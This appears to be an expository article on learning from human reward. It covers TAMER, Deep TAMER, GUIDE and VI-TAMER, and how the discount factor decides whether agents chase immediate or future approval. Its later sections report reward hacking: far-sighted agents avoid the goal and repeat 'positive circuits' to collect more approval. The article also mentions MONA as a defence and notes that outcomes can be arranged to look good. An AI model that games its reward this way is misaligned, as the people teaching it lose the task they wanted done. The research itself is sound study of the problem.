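# Myopic and Nonmyopic Learning from Human Reward

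## What an agent does with human reward, and what the discount factor decides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns which actions to take from a numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward before training starts, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for every second spent in a maze. In learning from human reward, a person, called the teacher, replaces that rule. The teacher watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, perhaps by pressing a key, and the agent receives the signal as a number. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes how people have taught agents this way to play Tetris, balance a pole and carry out a simulated cooking task. Developers of chat assistants use a related method, in which people judge replies.

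An agent that learns from human reward can choose the action it expects to earn the most reward immediately, which is myopic learning, or it can also count the reward it expects later, which is nonmyopic learning. The designer controls how much later reward counts with a single parameter, the discount factor.

### Return and the discount factor

Consider a robot on a floor marked out in squares, with a door eleven moves away by the shortest route. The robot's square is its state. Its actions are the moves up, down, left and right, and a rule that gives an action for every state is a policy. After each move the robot receives a reward, r. The return, G, is the sum of present and future reward, in which each reward shrinks by the discount factor γ (a number from 0 to 1) for every step that it lies ahead:

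G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The immediate reward, r₀, always counts in full. Suppose the robot receives 1 for the move through the door and 0 for every other move. At the start, the reward for the door is ten steps after the current step, so its discounted value is γ¹⁰.

| γ | A reward of 1, one step ahead | A reward of 1, ten steps ahead | A reward of 1 at every step, without end |
|---|---|---|---|
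| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 100 |

At γ = 0, the door has no effect on the robot's choices until the robot is beside it. At γ = 0.99, the door keeps nine tenths of its value from across the room. The last column also matters, because small rewards that continue for a long time can outweigh one large reward. At γ = 1, an endless stream of small rewards has infinite value.

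The discount factor applies per step, so how far ahead an agent looks in real time also depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone mention an earlier project with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds, where a reward one second ahead kept only about 0.13 of its value. In their own grid experiments, a step took about 800 milliseconds, so with the same γ a reward one second ahead would keep nearly all of its value. The choice of step also matters for language models. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) observes that accounts of training on human feedback often treat an entire response as a single action, although the same training can also be described token by token (a token is a word or part of one). A model can therefore learn to consider later rewards within a reply without considering rewards for future replies.

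### Value and advantage

The return from a state depends on what the agent does afterwards. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

Take γ = 0.9 and a robot that always heads straight for the door. Six moves away, V is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and a move towards the door has the same Q. A move away from the door costs two steps, one to go and one to come back, so its Q is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two quantities:

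A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage is 0 for the move towards the door and −0.11 for the move away. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes advantage as roughly how much better or worse an action is than the agent's performance under its current policy. An action's advantage can therefore change when the policy does. If an agent nearly always picks the worst of three actions, the second-best has a positive advantage, which turns negative once the agent has adopted the best one.

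Both moves in the example bring an immediate reward of 0, so the gap of 0.11 comes entirely from later rewards. Q and V are each sums of all the rewards to come, and subtracting V from Q leaves only the effect of this one choice on that sum. Because the advantage already includes later rewards, an agent that knew the advantages under the best policy could pick the highest in each state without looking further ahead.

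Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove the stronger result that when an agent uses these advantages as its reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. In every state the best action has an advantage of exactly 0, so the highest total reward available from any state is also 0, whatever the discount factor. Advantages estimated from data may not have a maximum of exactly 0 in every state, and then the discount factor can affect the best policy again.

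### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

In an episodic task, the episode ends when the robot reaches the door. The robot then starts again, and any reward it receives afterwards does not count towards its earlier actions. Knox and Stone turned an episodic task into a continuing one by sending the agent from the goal straight back to the start and still counting later reward towards earlier actions. The floor and the moves are the same in both versions, and a teacher watching the robot would see no difference.

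The episodic and continuing versions differ only in whether a square's value includes reward from later laps. With a reward of 1 at the door and γ = 0.99, the starting square is worth 0.90 in the episodic version and about 8.6 in the continuing one. At γ = 0 the two versions give the same values, because later reward counts for nothing in either.

### Two kinds of success

Knox and Stone distinguish two easily confused objectives. The learning objective is the quantity the designer builds the agent to maximise, such as the return at some γ. The task objective is what the teacher wants done. The agent has no access to the task objective, but people will judge the result by it.

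An agent can maximise its learning objective and still fail the task. If the robot receives a reward of 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0, every move brings the same immediate reward unless the robot is next to the door, so aimless wandering maximises the learning objective. If the teacher instead rewards each move towards the door, the myopic robot walks straight there. But at γ = 1, in a task that ends at the door, the walk earns only eleven points, while stepping back and forth earns a point every second move forever. A loop like this, with total reward above zero, is called a positive circuit. In both failures, a better optimiser would only settle on the wrong behaviour sooner.

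With a programmed reward, the designer could fix the mismatch by rewriting the reward rule. When the reward comes from a human teacher, the designer mostly controls the discount factor γ, whether the task is treated as episodic or continuing, and how thoroughly the agent optimises. Knox and Stone therefore want designers to choose a γ that suits the reward people naturally give, rather than expect people to fit their reward to γ. They concede that teachers can follow instructions and seem to adapt to the agent they are training. Some combinations of settings may still fail after instruction and practice, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

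### What reward can express at each extreme

At γ = 0, the teacher can use reward to convey only which action to take in each state. For example, the teacher might approve of a move to the left on one square and disapprove of it on another. The agent typically learns a human reward model, a function that predicts the teacher's reward for an action in a state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Because no future reward enters the sum, this prediction is also the action value. The problem therefore reduces to supervised learning, or predicting a number from labelled examples, for which researchers have older and better-tested tools.

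This simplicity makes more work for the teacher. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, write that she "must micromanage the agent's behavior". They consider far-sighted methods harder to design, but easier for the teacher when they work. With a myopic robot, she also has to know a good route. If someone pushes a cabinet across that route, the robot will keep driving into the cabinet, because she rewarded that move, until she teaches it another.

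When γ is near 1, a teacher can use reward to specify a goal as well as a route. To dictate a route, she can, for instance, give 0 for each move along it and −1 for each move off it. To specify only the goal, she can give 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, leaving the robot to find the route. She can also combine the two by rewarding the goal and adding some approval for keeping to one side of the room. At exactly γ = 1, a reward of 1 at the door doesn't favor shorter routes, because a long route and a short one earn the same total. Knox and Stone's example, which gives 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move, makes the shortest route best.

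A goal reward may need less teaching, and it still works when the cabinet is in the way, because the door remains worth reaching and an agent with a map can plan a way round. The agent might find a better route than any the teacher knows. These benefits require an agent that can plan, and maximising a far-sighted objective is computationally much harder than maximising a short-sighted one. They also require the teacher's rewards to describe a goal, and a teacher who gives praise along the way has described something else, perhaps without meaning to.

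### How far the agent looks and how far the teacher looked

The discount factor sets how far ahead the agent optimises, but the teacher may look further ahead when she judges an action. When she rewards a first move towards a door eleven moves away, she has already thought about the whole walk, so a robot with γ = 0 will complete it one approved move at a time. The robot will also repeat her mistakes, and it has no incentive to look for a shortcut she has missed.

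*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this separation. The agent optimises one step at a time, which the paper equates with γ = 0, but the reward for each step includes the teacher's estimate of how much it improves the agent's later prospects. The agent is therefore rewarded for a step's later benefits only when the teacher can recognise them. In the opposite arrangement, the teacher reports only whether the robot has reached the door, and an agent with γ near 1 works out how to get there. That agent can surpass the teacher, but it can also take a route that she would have stopped had she understood it.

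An agent can also go wrong by counting future value twice. Suppose a teacher rewards each move with its full action value at γ = 0.9. A robot beside the door gets 1 for going in, 0.81 for stepping away and 0.9 for returning. A myopic robot goes in. In an episodic task, a robot that sums these rewards with γ = 0.9 compares 1 for going in with about 8.5 for stepping away and returning forever, so it stays outside. Each reward already includes future value, which the robot counts again when it sums them. If the teacher gave advantages instead, going in would earn 0 and stepping away −0.19, and both robots would go in. The robot's behavior therefore depends heavily on what teachers mean by their rewards, and choosing γ cannot determine that.

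The timing of feedback matters separately. Foresight feedback comes before anyone has seen or simulated an action's consequences, and hindsight feedback comes afterwards. A teacher giving foresight feedback may think far ahead and still be wrong, while one giving hindsight feedback can respond to an outcome that the agent has arranged to look good.

### Eight cases

TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, trains an agent to take whichever action a model of the teacher's reward rates highest at that moment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone raised the discount factor γ in tasks that end at a goal, and the agents collected more predicted approval but did worse at the task. When they later removed the end of the task, agents could learn at γ = 0.99, and teachers could convey where the goal was as well as how to reach it. COACH, an algorithm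 by MacGlashan and colleagues, is based on evidence that people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent behaved before. When people compare two stretches of behaviour instead, researchers dispute whether they favour the one with more reward or the one with better decisions, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) is part of that dispute. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that developers of chat assistants had in effect set γ to 0 between turns. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) still classes fine-tuning on preferences as a "degenerate" form of sequential decision-making, in contrast to training agents that act in changing environments. In mathematics and long coding tasks, a designer can have every step marked or only the result. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) illustrates the second approach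 on other long tasks, with a single reward at the end of each episode and γ close to 1. MONA pairs a short-sighted agent with far-sighted approval to prevent reward hacking (the pursuit of high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want) that takes several steps to carry out.

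## Training an agent to maximise immediate approval: TAMER

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it for teachers who can tell good behaviour from bad but cannot write a reward rule and may not be able to do the task themselves.

At each time step, the agent checks whether the teacher has pressed the approval or disapproval key since the last one. If she has, the agent compares her reward with the reward its human reward model predicted, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The agent then observes the new state, uses the model to score every available action, and takes the action with the highest score.

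If the teacher has pressed nothing, the agent does not update the model. She may have looked away, or be satisfied and have stopped teaching, so the agent does not treat her silence as a reward of zero.

The agent also needs no separate rule for trying new actions. If it keeps choosing a bad action, a good teacher keeps punishing it until that action's predicted reward drops below another's, and the agent then tries the other action. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both of their test tasks, but they expected it to fail where the teacher does not know that a useful action exists.

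### Dividing one key press among recent actions

In Tetris, the agent places less than one piece per second, so the teacher has time to judge each placement before the next, and the agent applies her whole signal to the latest one. Actions come faster in Knox and Stone's other task, mountain car, in which a simulated car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds, and because people take time to react, it has already taken other actions by the time the teacher presses a key.

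The agent therefore gives each recent step a share of the credit, equal to the probability that the teacher was responding to that step. The designer supplies a probability density f for the teacher's delay. If a step began b seconds before the key press and ended a seconds before it, its credit is the area under f between those times:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so the density f is 2.5 throughout that interval. Suppose the teacher presses the approval key 0.10 seconds into the current step.

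| Step | Time before the key press (seconds) | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 (seconds) | Credit | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.10 to 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 1 back | 0.25 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 | left |
| 2 back | 0.40 to 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.375 | right |
| 3 back | 0.55 to 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.375 | right |
| 4 back | 0.70 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.125 | left |

The shares add up to 1. Three quarters of the credit goes to accelerating right and one quarter to accelerating left.

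Suppose the reward model has one weight for each direction, both starting at 0. The model predicts a reward of 0 for this mixture of actions. The teacher gave 1, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for right rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.75, to 0.075, and the weight for left rises to 0.025. Because the weight for right is now larger, the car will choose right.

The weight for accelerating left has also risen slightly, perhaps wrongly. If the teacher later presses the disapproval key after a stretch in which the car only accelerated left, that action receives all the credit for the reward of −1, and its weight falls to about −0.08. Mistakes in dividing the credit can thus cancel out over many presses if the surrounding actions vary. The actual model also used the car's position and speed as inputs, so accelerating right could score well on one slope and badly on another.

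In the version of TAMER that Knox and Stone used in 2014, the agent stores each step's share as a label for that step, and shares from successive presses add up. If the teacher in the example presses again 0.15 seconds later, the step with the most credit gets a label of 0.75 instead of 0.375. The teacher can therefore express degrees of approval with two keys, and Knox and Stone told participants that faster pressing meant stronger feedback.

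A flat density only crudely approximates human reaction times. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) proposed a gamma distribution, a curve with a single hump and a long tail. They based its shape on William Hockley's 1984 measurements of how long people took to search a display and press a button.

A curve of this kind cannot handle reward for something the agent has not done yet. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in a simulated kitchen, where teachers could attach reward to particular objects. When the agent faced an empty bowl or tray, 15 of 18 teachers rewarded that object although the agent had never handled it. The teachers seem to have been encouraging what they expected the agent to do next. TAMER would assign that reward to whatever the agent had just been doing.

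### Why immediate approval might be enough

In a typical program that learns checkers, the reward is 0 until the game ends, and the program has to work out which of its moves decided the result. A human teacher can object immediately to a move that loses no pieces now but will lead to defeat later. Knox and colleagues infer that human reward reflects an action's long-term value more closely than its immediate effects. Knox and Stone therefore treat the teacher's signal as "a direct label on recent state-action pairs". On this view, the labels already define a policy, and adding up future labels would waste computation.

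If that is right, an agent that did add them up would also risk counting the future twice. But in 2009 the claim was a conjecture. Knox and colleagues found their Tetris results encouraging, but they had not directly tested what teachers consider when they press a key.

Myopic learning still has practical advantages. Because it reduces to supervised learning, the reward model only has to rank the actions in each state correctly. Suppose the teacher would rate accelerating right 1 and accelerating left 0.2. After one key press, the weights are 0.075 and 0.025, far from her ratings, but the myopic agent already behaves as she wants. An agent with γ near 1 adds up predictions over many steps, so errors in their size can change its choice even when the ranking is correct in every state. This matters with a human teacher, who will tire long before the model has learned her exact ratings.

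The myopic agent also responds quickly. A single press can change its next action without any planning, so the teacher can see immediately whether her signal had the effect she wanted.

### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people taught Knox and Stone's Tetris agent. At least a quarter of them could not program, and Knox and Stone told none of them how the agent learned. Each teacher practised for two runs, and the results come from the third. For each possible placement of a piece, the agent computed how the board would change, including the removal of any completed lines, and the reward model scored that change. The agent could therefore apply what it learned from one board to boards it had never seen.

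By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a teacher:

| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
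| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, and the best autonomous methods were thousands of times better after three thousand or more. The comparison is loose, since different researchers built the agents and gave them different starting points. The policy-iteration agent, for example, began with hand-written weights that already cleared about 30 lines. Nine teachers is also a small group for a game with so much luck in it, and one agent visibly raised the group's average by clearing 809 lines in a single game. But both the early gap and the final gap are too large for these problems to explain.

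Mountain car is a harder test of the idea that the teacher can look ahead for the agent. The car must sometimes drive away from the goal, and a myopic agent will do so only if the teacher approves. Nineteen people taught it, over three runs of twenty episodes each. Knox and Stone compared their agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learned from a penalty of 1 per time step. They had tuned one version for total reward over the first three episodes and the other for total reward over all twenty. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout. They beat the second for the first five episodes and then performed about as well as it did.

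Agents trained by the five best teachers outperformed both versions of Sarsa(λ), while agents trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for twenty episodes. A computer science background did not explain the difference, since the four teachers without one did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Bowling from screen images

The 2009 agents used linear reward models, in which each prediction was a weighted sum of features that a designer had chosen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network but kept the myopic rule for choosing actions. The network took the screen of the Atari game Bowling as input.

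Two screen images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few hundred key presses. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained part of the network, without a teacher, to compress the images into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct the images. The teacher's feedback then had to train only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input. The agent also stored all past feedback and trained on samples of it every ten steps, more often than the teacher pressed a key, which was about once every 25 steps.

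Credit assignment was coarse because Warnell and colleagues assumed a feedback delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds. At about 20 frames per second, a single press applied to some 76 frames.

Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then taught a fresh agent for fifteen. After seven minutes the agents' average score passed the average of the teachers' own games, and after fifteen it passed that of a professional game tester. Six of the nine teachers produced an agent that bowled better than they did. Five other people taught the original linear TAMER agent from the same images, and it learned nothing useful. Two leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time also learned nothing useful in fifteen minutes. In earlier work, such agents trained for days and scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270.

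Bowling suits this kind of teaching because the teacher can see that the player is standing in a good place before it releases the ball, while the game gives no points until the pins fall. The result is strong evidence that approval can replace a delayed score in a game like this, but it provides little evidence about tasks in which a good early move is hard to recognise.

### What the teacher still has to supply

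In practice, a myopic agent needs less guidance than critics usually claim, because its reward model generalises from the actions the teacher has judged to similar ones. The teacher doesn't have to guide every step, but her feedback still has to rank the actions correctly wherever the situation calls for a different choice.

The agent also has no goal to pursue after the teacher leaves. Most of the Tetris teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further, and most of the agents then played with a fixed policy. An agent that learns from the game's own score can keep improving for thousands of games. Knox and Stone accepted in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010) that autonomous agents perform better in the long run, and wrote that the information the teacher provides limits a TAMER agent's performance.

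The Tetris score of 65.89 is not a good measure of that limit. By 2010 Knox and Stone had improved the algorithm and anecdotally reported scores five to ten times higher, so the original learner must have been part of what kept the score low. Deep TAMER also gives a reason to distinguish the limit from the teacher's own skill, because people can often judge a shot that they could not make. But a teacher cannot approve of a strategy whose merit she fails to see. An unfamiliar Tetris placement that helps forty pieces later would probably look like a mistake to her, and she would train the agent to avoid it.

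In some tasks, nobody could judge an action within a few seconds, because the behaviour is out of sight or its results arrive late. Knox and Stone left these tasks for future work. The assumption that the teacher has already considered an action's future effects is least plausible in such tasks.

### Live feedback since Deep TAMER

One response is to give the agent both the teacher's approval and a programmed reward. Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward*, includes two ways of combining them that consistently beat either signal alone. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tried a combination on a larger scale, with 50 teachers who had no training in the tasks or the algorithm.

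The teachers gave feedback by moving a mouse pointer over a scale, which produced a value at every step instead of an occasional key press. Zhang and colleagues assumed a fixed reaction time of one or two seconds, depending on the task, and shifted the feedback earlier by that amount. The agent added this value to the task reward and maximised the return with γ = 0.99. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the teacher's feedback, and after ten minutes it replaced the teacher for another ten.

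The three tasks were a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the agent was the seeker. In Bowling, all methods performed about equally well. In the two mazes, with the 15 teachers who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same algorithm without a teacher, and up to 50 per cent higher than that of an updated Deep TAMER. Averaged over all 50 teachers, it still led Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

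GUIDE's advantage over Deep TAMER may come from looking ahead, but the experiment cannot establish this because the two differed in other ways. GUIDE also received the task reward (10 for finding the target and −1 for every step), and its teachers gave richer feedback. Isolating the effect of the discount factor would require running GUIDE at γ = 0 and changing nothing else. The results do show that ten minutes of approval from an untrained person can be useful even when a programmed reward is available.

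Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the recordings of these 50 teachers and found that the same teacher often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They suggest that teachers reward exploration early on and later expect results. Fatigue and lapses of attention could produce similar inconsistencies, and their plots cannot separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts one fixed rating for each action will fit such ratings poorly. Knox and colleagues had already advised designers in 2009 to choose learning methods that can adapt as a teacher's ratings change.

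Ji and Chen addressed this by comparing ratings only within five-second windows, assuming that a teacher's standard hardly changes in that time. Ten ratings in a window yield 45 pairs, and for each pair the reward model learns which behaviour the teacher rated higher. Ratings that differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale count as a tie. Agents then trained without a teacher for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. With data from the 15 teachers with the highest test scores, this method beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With data from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, apparently because some teachers' ratings were too noisy.

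A second version combined the votes of the 50 reward models on each pair. It gave the best results throughout, and in both mazes it beat a reward that experts had written by hand. Ji and Chen recruited no new teachers, so the gain came entirely from better use of old feedback. However, a single person teaching her own robot could not use this method, because the vote needs feedback from many people on the same task.

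Recent surveys place TAMER among several ways of using live feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task reward, unlike methods such as GUIDE, which add to it. In robotics, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports promising results from combining approval with corrections. Approval helps the teacher discard bad examples before the robot learns from them, and corrections show the robot what it should have done, which a key press cannot do.

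### How far ahead the earlier systems looked

GUIDE's discount factor of 0.99 is ordinary for programmed reward, where designers rarely go below 0.9, but it would have been unusual in the first decade of work on human reward. When Knox and Stone surveyed earlier projects in 2014, they found that all had discounted future reward more heavily than is typical, and that nobody had noted this. For three of the publications, Knox and Stone had to ask the researchers what discount factor they had used.

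The lowest discount factor (γ) after TAMER's 0 was 0.7, in a software agent that learned social behaviour from users of a text-based online world. Two projects used 0.75, one of them in a simulated cooking task, and two others used 0.9. These agents looked only a short way ahead, since a reward loses half its value in about two steps at γ = 0.7, two to three at 0.75, and six to seven at 0.9.

The apparent exception is Pilarski and colleagues' 2011 project, which used γ = 0.99 and 5-millisecond steps. A reward lost half its value in about a third of a second, so the agent's horizon extended barely past the teacher's reaction delay. In Knox and Stone's grid experiments, where steps were much longer, a γ of about 0.2 would make an agent equally short-sighted.

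The survey cannot show that low discount factors caused these projects to succeed. Several of the systems also used a programmed reward or the teacher's suggestions about what to do, and researchers seldom publish the settings that failed. To find out how higher discount factors would have performed, Knox and Stone gave the reward models from the 19 mountain car teachers to agents that looked further ahead.

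## Agents that avoid the goal: future reward in tasks that end

Knox and Stone expected the far-sighted agents to do badly because they had noticed that teachers give more approval than disapproval, even to an agent that is performing poorly. In a task that ends at a goal, the approval stops when the agent reaches it. An agent that counts future reward may therefore collect more of it by avoiding the goal.

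### More approval than disapproval

Some of the evidence comes from the simulated kitchen where teachers rewarded empty bowls. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught Sophie, a robot in a computer game, to bake a cake. They dragged the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8 per cent of a teacher's signals were positive.

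Most teachers already favoured reward in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Knox and Stone, citing a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, put the number at 16 of 18. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first suspicion, that teachers gave more praise because the robot was doing more things right.

Teachers may have thought that Sophie needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from positive feedback. Sophie's algorithm did not change her behaviour immediately after a signal, so teachers may also have concluded that punishment did nothing and given up on it.

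The TAMER teachers favored positive reward even more consistently. Knox and Stone added up the positive and negative reward from 46 of them, 27 in Tetris and 19 in mountain car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris teachers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward, though many of those agents averaged less than one line.

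All of these agents were short-sighted, so the figures leave open how people would treat an agent that looks far ahead.

### One step from the door

Suppose the robot is standing beside the door, and the teacher gives 1 for every correct step and 0 for every wrong one. Going through the door earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping away earns 0, but stepping back earns 1 and leaves the robot beside the door again. If it does this forever, its return is

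0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

The teacher gives points to encourage the agent to go through the door, but the agent can also collect them by stepping back and forth. This loop is worth more than finishing when γ/(1 − γ²) is greater than 1, or when γ exceeds 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 50, compared with 1 for finishing.

A larger reward for reaching the goal helps little. If the teacher gives 10 for finishing, that raises the threshold only to 0.951. At γ = 0.99 she would have to give about 50, and at γ = 1 no finite reward is enough. If each key press gives a reward of 1, she would have to press the key about fifty times in roughly a second to give 50 for a single step.

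Punishing the step away from the door works much better. The table shows what the loop is worth for three values of that step's reward, while finishing is always worth 1.

| γ | Step away earns 0 | Step away earns −0.5 | Step away earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 2.11 | −0.53 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 24.6 | −0.50 |

With a punishment of −1, the two steps cancel out, but because the punishment comes before the reward, the loop is worth slightly less than 0 at every γ below 1. With a punishment of −0.5, the loop is still worth more than finishing when γ exceeds 0.823. A teacher could produce this weaker punishment unintentionally. If she punishes the wrong step by −1 only half the time and the agent counts her silence as 0, the reward model will learn an average of about −0.5.

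The threshold of 0.618 therefore applies only to a teacher who never punishes. Seventeen of the 18 kitchen teachers succeeded at γ = 0.75. About 30% of their signals were negative, which may have been enough to make loops unattractive at that discount factor.

Designers who write reward rules by hand had already encountered positive circuits. Knox and Stone cite two discussions from the late 1990s, one about a program that learned to ride a bicycle, but they knew of no earlier work that connected the problem to human reward. A programmer can rewrite the rule, but a human teacher would have to keep the total reward at or below zero around every loop the agent could make, which Knox and Stone suspected would be "severely unnatural" for her.

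### Nineteen stored reward models

The mountain car analysis isolates the effect of the discount factor, γ, by keeping the rewards the same. Knox and Stone froze the 19 teachers' reward models, each learned from the first 20 episodes of a session, and trained new agents on each model at 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. The agents used a version of Sarsa(λ) that also searched up to three steps ahead. An episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes, and Knox and Stone measured its performance over the last 500.

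At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 led to the same result.

These agents had learned their objective well. With all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. With 16 of them, it also collected more approval at every discount factor where the car stayed off the hilltop than at any where the car reached it. The other three models departed from this pattern by 15 per cent or less. An episode that lasts all 400 steps leaves more time to collect approval than one that ends early, and a far-sighted agent can exploit that.

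Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each one repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out. Mountain car seems especially prone to this because a teacher has to reward the car for rocking between the hills, and the agent can then keep rocking.

The learning curves at γ = 1 also support this. The agents performed well at first, some for much longer than others, and then dropped quickly to the worst possible score. As training made them better at collecting approval, they got worse at the task.

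The result at γ = 1 does not depend on the choice of algorithm, because repeating a positive circuit forever is then an optimal policy. For γ between 0 and 1, a different algorithm might have found policies with a higher return, so the exact shape of the decline is less certain.

A more serious objection is that the teachers had trained only myopic agents. None of them had seen a car circle to collect their approval, and they might have rewarded it differently if they had. To find out, Knox and Stone needed people to teach far-sighted agents live.

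### Teaching a far-sighted robot live

For the live study, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which learns a reward model as TAMER does but chooses actions by planning ahead. It uses value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours:

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s,a) + γV(s′)]

Here R̂(s,a) is the predicted human reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the state the action leads to. The agent already knows the map, so it knows s′ for every move. It updates the value of every state about 40 times during each 800-millisecond step, then takes the action with the highest value in the brackets.

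This planning let the robot adapt to changes in its reward model within a few steps, so Knox and Stone could attribute any failure to the learning objective instead of slow learning. Unlike the original TAMER, this version counted a teacher's silence as a reward of 0.

The task was a maze with 30 squares, in which the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Knox and Stone recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned ten to each of five discount factors. The teachers watched video instructions, moved the robot themselves and completed a practice session. They were asked to teach the robot "to find the water as fast as possible", using reward and punishment however they liked. The main session ended when the robot had reached the water five times, which required at least 95 steps, or had taken 300 steps.

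Knox and Stone excluded people who had mistyped their identification code or given very little feedback, along with sessions that had logging errors. This left 42 teachers: 10 at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1.

Success declined as γ rose. Knox and Stone used Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, to compare how many robots reached the goal all five times. Compared with γ = 0, the p-value was 0.4444 at γ = 0.7, 0.0325 at 0.9 and 0.0006 at 1. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if γ had no effect. These values correspond to robots reaching the goal all five times for all 10 teachers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1.

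The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is hard to attribute to chance, even with groups this small. The result at γ = 0.9 is weaker and would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for three comparisons. At γ = 0.7, only one teacher fell short of full success. The study is good evidence against γ = 1 in this task, but it gives little reason to prefer γ = 0 to γ = 0.7.

### How the teachers responded

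In each group, the teachers whose robots never reached the goal had all given a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any of the other teachers. Without positive circuits, it would be strange for the worst robots to receive the most favourable feedback. The ratio that separated these teachers from the others fell as the discount factor γ rose, so a mix of reward and punishment that worked at a low γ could fail at a higher one.

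The balance of reward and punishment that teachers gave also varied with the discount factor. All ten teachers at γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, as did five of the eight at 0.7. At 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward. Over the whole study, 66.7 per cent of teachers gave more reward than punishment.

Knox and Stone offer two explanations. Teachers who gave too much reward may have failed at high γ, leaving only the more punitive ones among the successful teachers. Teachers may also have adjusted to how their robot behaved. The first explanation cannot account for the whole pattern, because the ratio also fell with γ among all 42 teachers, successful or not (a rank correlation of −0.54), and Knox and Stone had assigned them to the groups at random. The teachers must have been reacting to what the robots did, either by changing their approach or because a circling robot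 gave them more to punish.

One teacher at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. In the kitchen, some teachers may have abandoned punishment because it, too, seemed to have little effect. People seem to rely on whichever signal has a visible effect, so the preference for reward found in earlier studies may depend partly on the agents those teachers were training. But at γ = 1, adjusting their feedback was not enough for six of the seven teachers to get their robots to the goal five times.

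### How common positive circuits are

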